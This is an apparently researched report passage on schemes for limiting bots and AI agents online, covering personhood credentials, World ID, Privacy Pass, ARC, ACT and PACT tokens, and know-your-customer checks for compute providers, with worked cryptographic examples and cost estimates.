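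*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for these credentials, without endorsing a particular system. Its 32 authors worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford and some twenty other organisations. Part of their argument rests on the fear that if fake accounts overwhelm social media and public consultations, institutions will start demanding legal identification for ordinary online activity. They cite a Chinese government proposal to do roughly that. They therefore compare the credential more with an internet of identity checks than with today's fairly anonymous internet.

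### Why older checks are weakening

Adler and colleagues point to two trends. AI systems are getting harder to tell from people online, in what they write, how they look on video and how they use a website. They are also getting cheaper and easier to obtain, partly because anyone can run an open-weight model without a provider monitoring its use. Fake participants were already a problem. In 2017, bots using much cruder methods than today's sent nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator's consultation on net neutrality.

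Each existing defence has a flaw. Adler and colleagues expect CAPTCHAs and behavioural checks to weaken until a site can't stop software without also turning away many people. Fees and card checks burden poorer users and don't deter profitable abuse. Tools that detect AI-generated text miss an account that only likes and reposts what real people have written. A selfie with a driving licence gives the site far more information than it needs, and AI can fake the picture. Phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys fall short because one person can have many of each.

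More than two years later, the prediction about behaviour looks about half right. The best models now answer most easy questions about static images, but detectors trained on particular agents still recognise those agents almost perfectly. The argument about phone numbers and email addresses is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good AI becomes.

### Two things AI can't do

Adler and colleagues hold that AI systems can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. Enrolment is protected because software can't appear in person at an office. The credential is protected once it is issued because forging one would mean solving mathematical problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

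Enrolment needn't happen in person, which weakens the offline barrier. An issuer may accept a passport over the internet on the grounds that its holder once went through a process that software couldn't. The barrier then works only as well as the remote check of the passport.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for any such system:

- **A limit on credentials.** The issuer gives each person at most one, and checks this at enrolment. Credentials also expire, or holders have to show from time to time that they are still the person who enrolled, so that a stolen or transferred credential doesn't work for ever.
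- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** A holder appears at each service under a pseudonym that works only there. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. The issuer stores as little as it can about the holder, and a service learns only that the visitor has a valid credential or, if the visitor agrees, one not yet used there.

These requirements pull against each other, because counting people normally means keeping a record of who they are.

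### From enrolment to a pseudonym

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to meet both requirements with existing cryptography. With a passport as the evidence, it would work roughly like this:

1. The applicant shows the issuer the passport. The issuer checks that nobody has used that passport to enrol before and records its number, but not which credential it led to.
2. The applicant's phone creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. Each applicant may add exactly one.
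3. When the holder visits a service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the issuer's list". The service learns that the visitor is on the list, but not which entry is theirs.
4. The phone also computes a code called a nullifier from the private key and the name of the service. The service stores the code and checks whether it has seen it before.

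The nullifier is *n* = *H*(*k*, *s*), where *k* is the private key, *s* identifies the service and *H* is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same key and service always give the same nullifier. The idea comes from electronic cash, where a similar code shows that someone is trying to spend a coin twice.

A visitor could defeat this by sending an invented nullifier, so the proof has to cover the nullifier as well. In World ID, the largest system of this kind, the phone computes the nullifier as part of the proof, according to a copy of the white paper kept by World DAO. A valid proof then shows that the nullifier came from a key on the list.

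### One holder, two services

Suppose Maryam uses her credential to join a gardening forum and a ticket site, each of which allows one account per holder. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| What happens | Code the service receives | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Maryam joins the forum | 7F3A | Opens an account |
| Maryam joins the ticket site | C19E | Opens an account |
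| Maryam tries to open a second forum account with a new email address | 7F3A | Finds a match and refuses |
| Her neighbour joins the forum with his own credential | 2B60 | Opens an account |

If the forum and the ticket site compare records, they can't tell whether the same key produced the forum's 7F3A and the ticket site's C19E. The issuer can't help them, because it has never seen Maryam's private key. But the forum can ban 7F3A, which stops Maryam from returning with the same credential. The ticket site could limit a tout to four seats in the same way, however many email addresses he had.

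Even when the cryptography works perfectly, deciding what counts as one service involves a trade-off between privacy and enforcement. In World's design, according to World DAO, a developer specifies an application and an action, and a person is unique within that context. If the ticket site uses one context for everything, it can keep a banned tout out of every concert, but the code also links each customer's purchases. If it uses a new context for each concert, it can still enforce the four-seat limit, but the code no longer shows that the same person bought tickets last month or that the site banned them.

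A service can allow each person more than one account. Adler and colleagues mention a limit of three unlinked accounts, which would let someone keep a professional account separate from a private one.

The protection covers only the credential. The two sites can still link Maryam's accounts if she gives both the same email address or uses a browser with a distinctive fingerprint. Adler and colleagues say their proposal doesn't fix this.

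### How an issuer can tell that an applicant is new

The idea predates concern about AI. Cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and economists came to a similar idea from the problem of trust. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an argument by Friedman and Resnick that easily replaced pseudonyms harm communities, because members have to distrust every newcomer. They proposed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. Later, blockchain projects wanted to give each person one vote or one share of a currency, and the term "proof of personhood" comes from that work. Most of these systems stayed small. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

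Every personhood credential scheme has to work out whether an applicant has enrolled before. Government documents are the obvious evidence, since the state has already done most of the checking. They vary in strength. A passport, for example, is harder to obtain twice than a library card. Many passports also contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a licence. However, Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document. Somebody with two nationalities may also have two passports.

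Nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, so biometrics leave out fewer people, but false matches become more likely as more people enrol. Software that unlocks a phone compares one face with one stored record, whereas an issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled to show that the applicant is new. If each comparison wrongly reports a match with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, the probability that an honest newcomer is falsely matched is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* when *N* people have enrolled. With *f* at one in a billion, that is about 1.8% at 18 million people and 63% at a billion. This helps explain why World chose the iris, which World DAO's copy of the white paper calls the best means of verifying uniqueness on a global scale. An issuer also has to trust the scanner, and error rates may differ between demographic groups.

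In-person meetings can avoid the need for both documents and body measurements. At a "pseudonym party", everyone gathers at the same time, and each person can collect only one token because nobody can be in two places at once. Two currency projects, PopCoin and Encointer, use such gatherings, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). Few other tests meet Douceur's condition that everyone be tested at the same moment. But people have to turn up, perhaps repeatedly, and those at each gathering have to trust those at the others not to hand out extra tokens.

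The last method is vouching by acquaintances. In Duniter, software for running such currencies, members certify one another, and rules about the shape of the resulting network and the timing of certificates limit how many fake accounts can join. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that they have only one credential, since someone with two separate circles of friends may get one through each. Douceur had also already shown how a colluding group can admit invented members.

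Combining methods may therefore work better than choosing one. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in which trusted authorities issue credentials that attest to uniqueness, and people issue one another separate credentials that reflect reputation and real-world dealings. People can vouch well for reputation and dealings, but the authorities have better evidence of uniqueness.

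### The power of issuers

An issuer that decides who counts as a person online has considerable power, especially if it is the only one. It may hold sensitive data and favour some services over others. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, which a service would find hard to notice because the proof is designed to hide which entry on the list a visitor is using.

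Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software, minimal data and perhaps a right to have an issuer delete one's records. They also suggest a consortium of governments and organisations, on the model of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. These safeguards are reasonable, though people propose most of them for any powerful institution. Audits might help detect invented people if an auditor can compare the number of keys on the list with the number of applicants who enrolled.

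Adler and colleagues' main answer is to have several issuers. Someone who objects to iris scans could use a credential based on a passport, and an issuer that behaved badly would lose applicants. But having several issuers loosens the limit on each person. If a ticket site accepts three issuers and sells four seats per credential, one person could buy twelve. Adler and colleagues accept this because someone with three accounts can do much less damage than someone with a hundred. They call credentials "bounded" when each person can get more than one, but not many.

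A service can tighten the limit on accounts per person by accepting only issuers whose applicants barely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers could also check with one another whether an applicant has already used the same identity card. But this would bring back some of the linking that people may have tried to avoid by choosing a particular issuer, and Adler and colleagues offer no complete solution.

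Having several issuers also helps only if services accept their credentials. A small forum will probably accept whichever credential most of its visitors have, so one issuer could still dominate, much as one company's list of approved agents could.

### Losing a credential

Suppose Maryam drops her phone in a river. If the issuer recorded only that somebody had enrolled with her passport, it doesn't know which key to cancel. It can refuse a replacement, which locks her out, or grant one, which leaves two valid keys on the list. If it had recorded which key was hers, it could replace that key, but it would then hold a link between her passport and her credential.

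For recovering a lost credential, Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, hardware tokens and security questions that don't identify the holder. They say an issuer that must keep identifying information for recovery should encrypt it. They also point out that if credentials expire quickly, a holder who loses one has only a short wait until the next renewal, and she could use another issuer in the meantime. They think a somewhat unreliable recovery process may be worth accepting to protect privacy.

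That seems acceptable for a gardening forum and much less so for a service that pays benefits. Recovery also can't be too easy, because in the simple scheme above a new private key gives its holder a new code everywhere, so every service's count for that person restarts and any bans lapse. Short expiry periods cause the same problem unless the holder keeps the old key at renewal or the system carries the pseudonyms over.

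World's white paper (World DAO's copy) sets a higher standard, which is that people should always be able to recover their credential, even after losing all their information. Biometrics give an issuer an advantage here, because someone who has lost their phone can still have their iris scanned. But the issuer still needs some link between the iris and the key to cancel the right credential.

### World ID

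Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World, formerly called Worldcoin. According to Citation Needed's critical account, *Worldcoin*, a person joins by downloading an app and finding one of the project's scanners, called Orbs, which photographs their irises. The Orb checks that the applicant is human, and the system compares the iris with those of earlier applicants, allowing for small differences between scans of the same eye. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID. For later checks, the phone's camera captures the user's face for comparison with a record from the Orb. This comparison happens on the phone, according to World's official description, cited in *BioBind* (2026), a paper on a rival design.

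Counts of World's users differ because not everyone who joins has their irises scanned by an Orb. According to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*, 26.1 million people had an ID in April 2025, but only 12.35 million had been scanned. The latest figures, from Eightco (2026), an investor in World, are for July 2026 and show over 39 million members, with over 18 million verified by an Orb. Only the verified members matter here, since the others haven't shown that they are unique.

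Enrolment in World seems to have slowed. The number of verified people grew by about half a million a month between April 2025 and March 2026, when The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reported nearly 18 million. Four months later, it was still only "more than 18 million". World had rewarded people for joining with its own cryptocurrency, but in July it began to wind down growth based on those rewards and turn to paid verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. This removes a reason to enrol, though it may eventually ease a concern that Adler and colleagues raised about financial ties between issuers and holders.

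Use of World ID is also modest. World announced in April 2026 that people had used it more than 450 million times, and Eightco's figure for July was 475 million. Both numbers are rounded, but the difference suggests roughly one or two uses per verified person in three months.

World had only about 1.1 million users in North America in the spring, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is well under 1% of the population, so an American ticket site that required a World ID would lose nearly all its customers. The tools World has announced for such businesses do not depend on every customer having one. Its Concert Kit helps artists reserve some tickets for verified people, and Tinder gives verified users a badge.

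### Tools for banks and for agents

On 18 October 2026, World announced a package for banks, which it called its "first industry-specific push" (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). The package combines the World ID app, a version for Zoom and AgentKit, a tool for AI agents (FinWave Japan, *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表*, 2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes it as a mix of liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification.

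Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck are among the first adopters, and participating firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff (Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). On Zoom, a blue badge signals that a caller is human and is who they claim to be. A personhood credential would show only that the caller is a real person, but a bank that fears a fake video of its finance director also needs to know which person is calling.

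AgentKit is closer to the original proposal. A verified person lends their World ID to one or more agents, so a service can tell that there is a person behind each agent and when several agents belong to the same person. Unchained reports a demonstration in which agents found an online shop, applied a discount and bought hats, with a limit of one per verified person. All 500 hats went to buyers in four countries, and nobody got a second hat by creating extra agents. The trial shows that a limit per person can work when agents do the shopping. It is weaker evidence that the limit would withstand abuse, because few people would go to much trouble for a second hat.

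Adler and colleagues hoped that voluntary verification would make agents without a credential look suspicious, much as widespread signing would for unsigned agents. But credentials aren't easy to get yet. By October, about nine times as many people had set up a Muse agent in the United States and Canada as World ID had reported in total for North America in the spring, so a missing credential is almost no evidence about an agent's owner.

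### Studies of users

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Adler and colleagues, explored why people enrol or decline. In October 2024, the researchers interviewed 23 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union for about 90 minutes each about their perceptions and preferences. They used the interviews to develop design recommendations on security, usability and trust.

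The sample leans heavily towards people who would find such a system easy. Of the participants, 61% were aged 25 to 34, 87% had a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology. All of them already used services that asked them to prove they were human. The 23 interviews can show what people worry about, but not how common each worry is. They also provide little evidence about the older and less confident users for whom Adler and colleagues expect frequent checks to be hardest.

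Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, is more optimistic. He told Fortune that the public has reacted to the Orb much as it did to Apple's fingerprint reader, which also took time to gain trust. The comparison is a little generous, because the fingerprint reader came with a phone people already wanted and they didn't have to travel to use it.

### Behind the account, but perhaps not at the keyboard

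A personhood credential shows that there is a person behind an account, but not that the person is the one using it. Maryam can enrol, join the forum and let an agent write every post, and the forum will receive the same valid code throughout.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an agent and tells it to deceive people. They reply that the fraudster has one profile instead of hundreds, and loses it when caught. That answer is strong where the harm comes from one person running many accounts, as with votes, reviews and free trials, but weaker where one account can do serious damage or where people want to talk to people. One of the paper's scenarios is a social network that wants "real human-to-human discussion". Credentials could keep thousands of invented members off that network, but they couldn't stop real members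 from sending agents in their place. A service that forbids this still needs to detect agents, for instance by looking for accounts that are active at all hours.

The guarantee also assumes that the holder keeps the credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of the cost of Sybil attacks, limits its conclusions to credentials that nobody can resell or share.

A service needs a further check to show that someone is present at a particular moment. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that such checks must also connect a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. Some products attempt this. The Zoom check compares the caller's Orb record, a live selfie and the current video frame, while the software company Vercel lets developers require human verification at any step of an agent's work, according to ForkLog. World has also drafted a design in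 which a sealed part of a cloud server compares faces and signs the result, and a proof then ties that result to the user's credential and the service's request (*BioBind*). These checks cover single moments, and a customer who looks into a camera to approve a payment may not have read what the agent is about to buy.

Attribution also remains limited. A service can ban the holder of a credential, but the ban applies only on that service, because no other service can recognise the same person. Someone who loses money to a verified agent can't use the credential to identify and sue the agent's owner, because it was designed not to reveal the owner's identity.

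## Limiting use without learning who the user is

Services that limit each account often have no interest in who their customers are. They want, for example, to stop anyone from taking hundreds of free trials or using most of a small server. Supporters of anonymous rate limits think services can do this without asking for a name, or even for proof that the visitor is human.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes the main case for judging visitors by what they do, such as whether they are attacking the site or gaming the adverts. Its examples include someone who automates a ticket booking because sales open at night, and a visually impaired visitor who uses a screen reader. Both may look odd to a bot detector, but neither is doing any harm. If a server can handle 100 requests a second and 200 arrive, it has to refuse half, and knowing which came from people doesn't increase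 its capacity.

Cloudflare would let large crawlers identify themselves, since they make millions of requests and have little need for privacy. People and their AI assistants make few requests each, and Cloudflare wants them to have tools that "prove behavior without proving identity".

The argument is strong where the problem is volume. It is weaker for a news site funded by advertising, which earns nothing when a well-behaved agent reads one article without displaying an advert. It doesn't help a forum that wants human members, or prevent harm that a single account can do. A site also usually has to see several actions by the same visitor to judge their behaviour, and anonymity makes those actions hard to link.

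### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare calls this difficulty the rate limit trilemma. A system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, and it gets two of the three:

- A decentralised and anonymous system is what the web offers by default. A blocked visitor can open a new account and start with a clean record.
- A decentralised and accountable system makes visitors identify themselves, for example with a "Log in with" button, which also tells another company which sites they use.
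- An anonymous and accountable system probably needs governance, meaning that somebody sets rules for the participants and enforces them. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that achieves both for the same party.

Cloudflare doesn't prove any of this, but Douceur's result about networks without a central authority supports the first pair. The second pair is less convincing, because a login button run by a company such as Google is an odd example of decentralisation.

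World ID is a fair example of the third pair because it relies on a single issuer. If a service accepted several issuers, accountability would weaken but not disappear, so the trilemma looks more like a trade-off of degree than a strict choice of two. Cloudflare seems to treat it that way too. The same article calls decentralisation "mandatory on the open Web" but still proposes pursuing both anonymity and accountability.

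"Accountable" here means only that a visitor who misbehaves loses access. Rescorla and Barnes accept that anonymous authentication rules out abuse controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity. Their own scheme supports neither lists of banned bots nor audits of what a bot has done.

### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass is the established way to limit anonymous visitors. It began in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their IP addresses, from repeated Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work among four roles. The client is the visitor's browser or agent, and the origin is the website. The attester checks something about the client, and the issuer grants tokens to clients that pass.

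1. The client asks the origin for a page. The origin replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. If the client already holds a suitable token, it goes straight to step 5. Otherwise it goes to an attester, which might set a CAPTCHA, examine the device or confirm that the client has a valid account somewhere.
3. If the client passes, it sends the issuer a request for a token, usually through the attester. The request hides the token's contents.
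4. The issuer signs the hidden contents and returns them. The client removes the disguise and has a signed token.
5. The client repeats its request to the origin with the token attached. The origin checks the signature, checks that nobody has spent this token before, and lets the client in.

The origin learns that the client passed a check its issuer accepts, but not who the client is or, if the issuer works with several attesters, which one did the check.

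An AI company could be the attester for its own customers' agents. In an example from Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), each user logs in to the AI platform and can get 100 tokens an hour. A website could then limit each user of a shared agent without learning their names. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer can stop trusting a platform that lets its users get too many tokens.

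### Signing something without seeing it

A blind signature provides this protection by letting the issuer sign a message it can't read. In the version based on RSA, a widely used form of encryption, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, and keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, gives back the original number.

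The client picks a random token number *m* and a random number *r* to disguise it, then sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*. The client divides by *r* to get the signature *m*^*d*.

Let *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, which are far too small for real use. The client picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. It computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the power *d* = 7 and divides by 33, which leaves 28. The client divides 28 by *r* to get 14. The token is the pair (5, 14). The website checks it by cubing 14 and dividing by 33, which leaves 5, the value of *m*.

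The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the website saw 5 and 14. They can't match the two pairs even if they pool their records, because other tokens would have produced the same request. For example, a client with *m* = 10 and *r* = 16 would also have sent 7. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that this protection doesn't depend on any calculation being hard, so someone with a future quantum computer couldn't work out who had used the old tokens, even though they could forge new ones.

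The signature only keeps the token itself from revealing which client fetched it. If a client fetches a token and uses it a second later from the same network address, the timing and the address may still link the two steps. Where one company plays all the roles, Davidson and colleagues therefore want a delay between the steps or a service that hides the client's address.

### Where single-use tokens fall short

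Privacy Pass handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mostly for services that hide people's IP addresses. It has three weaknesses as a way to control AI agents.

Nobody can withdraw an individual token once the client has it. If a client with 100 tokens starts attacking a site on its second visit, the site can refuse that request, but the other 98 tokens still work. The issuer could cancel its signing key, but that would also cancel every honest client's tokens.

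Each token also works only once. A client making 1,000 requests needs 1,000 signatures, or about 500 KB of extra traffic with RSA. It can't safely show one token to two sites, because they could match the token and link the client's visits. A website can't tell whether ten tokens came from one client or ten, so it can't set its own limit per client and has to rely on the token issuer to enforce one.

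The third problem is that new issuers find it hard to earn trust. A website that suffers abuse has no built-in way to report how good an issuer's tokens were, so it has little reason to try an unfamiliar issuer. It is also hard to contain the damage when one of an issuer's attesters is compromised. Davidson and colleagues explain that a website can't tell the bad tokens from the good ones and may have to reject them all, including those of people who passed a sound check.

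### Five uses from one credential

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the second weakness. The client contacts the issuer once and gets a credential that it can use a fixed number of times at each site. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) lists account creation among the operations that sites often limit in this way.

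Suppose an email provider allows five new accounts per credential. For each sign-up, the client picks a number *i* from 0 to 4 that it hasn't used with that provider before. It computes a tag, *t* = *H*(*c*) / (*k* + *i*), where *k* is a secret in the credential and *H*(*c*) is a value derived from the provider's name and other details of the token request. The division uses a kind of arithmetic that is very hard to reverse. The client sends *i*, *t* and a proof that it computed the tag from a genuine credential. The tags below are made up.

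| Sign-up | Number | Tag | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8D20 | Opens an account |
| Second | 0 | 41FB | Opens an account |
| Third | 4 | C7A9 | Opens an account |
| Fourth | 1 | 0E36 | Opens an account |
| Fifth | 2 | 95D4 | Opens an account |
| Sixth, with an old number | 3 | 8D20 | Finds the tag in its records and refuses |
| Sixth, with a new number | 5 | 6B1E | Refuses, because the highest number allowed is 4 |

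The provider can't tell whether the first five tags came from one person or five. The sixth attempt fails because the client has run out of numbers, and reusing one reveals that the same credential was behind the earlier sign-up. The provider learns a little even before the sixth attempt, because two sign-ups with the same number but different tags must come from different credentials.

The same credential would give five more uses at another site, with tags that nobody can match to those from the first site. But a site needs the issuer's secret key to check the tags, so the issuer and the site must be the same party or share a provider. For example, a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare.

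According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025), the Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers review it. On 22 July 2026 the group stopped work on Yun and colleagues' draft, which expired in September, because of the risk from quantum computers. An attacker with a powerful enough one could reverse the division and recover *k* + *i* from a tag. Tags from one credential give values within a few units of each other, so the attacker could group sign-ups that the provider had recorded years before.

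Patton described a possible fix that computes tags from a random polynomial, which would hide the link permanently. However, the work for each credential would grow in proportion to the number of uses, and the limit would apply across all sites combined instead of to each site separately. The group concluded that it couldn't find an attractive version.

### A balance that the service can cut

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card whose balance the shop can't see. In *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), the client proves that it holds enough credit for a request. The old credential immediately stops working, and the service returns a new one that holds the remaining balance and looks unrelated to the old one. The five sign-ups would reduce the balance from five to zero, leaving no credit for a sixth.

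This exchange also lets the service withdraw access by declining to return a new credential. The visitor carries a hidden balance that reflects past behaviour, and the service can deduct more from it for a suspicious request than for an ordinary one. The service can therefore penalise ten slightly suspicious requests without knowing that they came from the same client, which partly solves the problem of judging behaviour without tracking users.

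ACT allows only one request at a time per credential, because the client has to wait for its refund. This stops people from sharing copies, but it could slow down an agent that needs to open twenty pages at once. If the connection drops before the refund arrives and the service has deleted its record, the client has to get a new credential.

Cloudflare measured the server time needed for each use. A single-use token of the faster kind takes about 0.16 milliseconds to issue and check, ARC takes 0.74 and ACT takes 1.79. These times are small, but would be noticeable on a site with heavy traffic.

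| | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per credential | One | A fixed number at each site | Until the balance runs out |
| Can the service withdraw it? | No | No | Yes, at the next use |
| Several uses at once | Yes, with several tokens | Yes | No |
| Could a quantum computer link old uses? | No | Yes | No |
| IETF status | Published | Abandoned in July 2026 | Individual drafts from February 2026 |

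ACT therefore has the better prospects, but it is far from a standard. The working group had not adopted either of the two ACT drafts when they were last revised in February, and both were due to expire on 17 August. Work on the general idea continues, and in August Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow*, proposed a way for a website to send a client an updated credential when it spends a token. Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents.

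### Paying to get in

All of these schemes leave open what a client must do to get its first credential. One option is to charge for it, and the buyer can still use the service anonymously. Least Authority's *How Anonymous Credentials Redefine Digital Access* describes how this works in PrivateStorage, an online storage product. A customer pays by card, receives a voucher and exchanges it for a batch of tokens. The company knows who paid, but it can't connect the payment to the tokens or to what the customer stores.

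Mozilla (2026) favours paid subscriptions as evidence because each one "costs an attacker the same as a real user", but the two stand to gain very different amounts. A fee of $5 per credential would deter a spammer who makes 10 cents from each account. A tout who gets four tickets per credential and makes $50 on each resale would pay $150 for thirty credentials and earn $6,000. The fee would have to exceed $200 to stop him, which would also stop nearly every fan.

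A $5 fee is ten minutes' pay for someone who earns $30 an hour and two and a half hours' pay for someone who earns $2. Some people also have no card to pay with. Fees therefore work best when they are low enough that most honest users barely notice them, and against abuse that earns very little per account.

A service can also require a visitor's device to complete a calculation, as Cloudflare does for its temporary accounts. This needs no card and reveals nothing about the visitor, but it is even less fair to poor users. Suppose the calculation takes ten seconds on a rented server processor that costs 4 cents an hour, and a minute on a cheap phone. An abuser could get 10,000 credentials for about $1.11. To raise the price to $1 per credential, the calculation would have to take 25 hours on the server, which would mean more than six days on the phone. These figures are invented, but the conclusion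 isn't sensitive to them.

Making each step of a calculation depend on the one before, as Cloudflare does, stops an abuser from finishing it faster by splitting it among many processors, but the abuser can still run a different calculation on each. Requiring computation may help a site through a sudden flood of requests, since it slows every sender down a little. It looks weak as a barrier to agents, because two agents got past the computational puzzles in the French honeysite study.

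### Collecting many credentials

The cryptography limits what a client can do with each credential, but the number of credentials a client can get depends on the issuer's check before issuing them. If one party can collect a hundred credentials, a limit of five uses per credential becomes a limit of 500. Allowing only one credential per person would prevent this, but the issuer would have to recognise everyone it has already enrolled.

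The most ambitious attempt to manage without such an issuer is Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge and the shopping platform Shopify, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Participants at a workshop the month before had agreed that the most important use was to save visitors from repeating checks they had already passed elsewhere, and that AI agents in browsers should benefit too, according to Schlesinger's (2026) summary.

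In the design Mozilla describes, any site that knows something scarce about its users can act as an "Anchor" and vouch for them. A VPN company, for example, could give each subscriber a few anonymous endorsements. When a subscriber visits a newspaper's site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a balance, much like ACT. The newspaper learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one, since that would reveal something about the visitor. An agent could use its user's credentials, or its operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its agents.

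The number of credentials one party can collect then depends on every Anchor a site accepts. If a party can get *a*₁ credentials through the first Anchor, *a*₂ through the second and so on, and each credential allows *L* uses, the party gets *L* × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …) uses in total. Suppose the email provider with the limit of five accepts endorsements based on email addresses, phone numbers and VPN subscriptions. Someone with twenty addresses, one phone and one subscription could open 110 accounts. Without the email-based Anchor, they could open ten. People can get any number of email addresses for free, so Mozilla's description of them as naturally scarce seems too generous.

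Hiding the Anchor makes this worse, because a site can't give visitors with strong endorsements more initial access than those with weak ones. Mozilla concedes that the starting limit has to suit the weakest Anchor on the list. Visitors can earn more access through good behaviour, but presumably a patient abuser can too. Visitors with no endorsement could start with a CAPTCHA instead, although Mozilla considers CAPTCHAs ineffective against bots.

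Mozilla has a partial answer to bad issuers. Each visitor's browser would send an encrypted record of its Anchor, and several computers would jointly work out how much abuse came through each Anchor without seeing any individual record. A site could then stop accepting Anchors with poor scores. The site would find out only after the abuse had happened, and the Anchor's honest users would lose their endorsements too. This is still a real improvement on Privacy Pass, which gives sites no such information. The scores might also help a new Anchor show that it is reliable.

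*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported that PACT was not live at the end of July, and Mozilla says the whole design still needs rigorous analysis. The blog rud.is (2026) predicts that abusers will collect tokens in bulk from the Anchors, and that the remedy will be hardware attestation, in which a device's manufacturer vouches for the device and its software. That would make credentials much scarcer, since each would need a physical phone or computer. Apple's version of Privacy Pass has worked this way since 2022, and Google abandoned a more intrusive scheme in 2023. Cloudflare shares some of the worry about where anonymous proofs could lead, including that sites may start to demand them. It says it would give up if attestation by particular manufacturers became the only signal that works.

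## Identity checks by compute and model providers

An AI agent needs a computer to run on and a model to direct it, and most people get at least one of these from a company that already bills them. Supporters of know-your-customer checks want those companies to verify their customers' identities. A small website, such as a gardening forum, can't check passports, and few of its members would send one. A small number of cloud and AI companies could check each customer once and keep the record in case something went wrong. Someone who runs agents would then show a document to one or two suppliers instead of to every website the agents visit.

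Companies that supply an agent's server or model have more power over the agent than a website does. They can stop it from working anywhere, whereas a ticket site can only close its account on that site. Banks have verified their customers for decades, which provides a precedent and a long record of what goes wrong.

### A proposal for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require customer identity checks by companies that rent out computing power, mainly large cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They wanted early warning of dangerous AI models and a way to stop foreign armed forces from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy.

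The checks would apply only to customers who use a very large amount of computing. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and having the government revise the figure as training methods improve. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total use without looking at their data. A provider might send warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the check.

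A company above the threshold would give its name, proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify its key staff and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers. The provider would verify these details, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would also keep a record of the customers it accepted and refused.

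Providers would report customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. Grounds for a report might include being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing power than leading models normally need.

The history of banking suggests that such rules work only when enforced. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but more customers also evaded the rules by splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to do the same by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. They want providers to compare customer information, perhaps using cryptography that reveals only the names two companies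 have in common, though US competition law may make this difficult.

### The Commerce Department's proposal for cloud accounts

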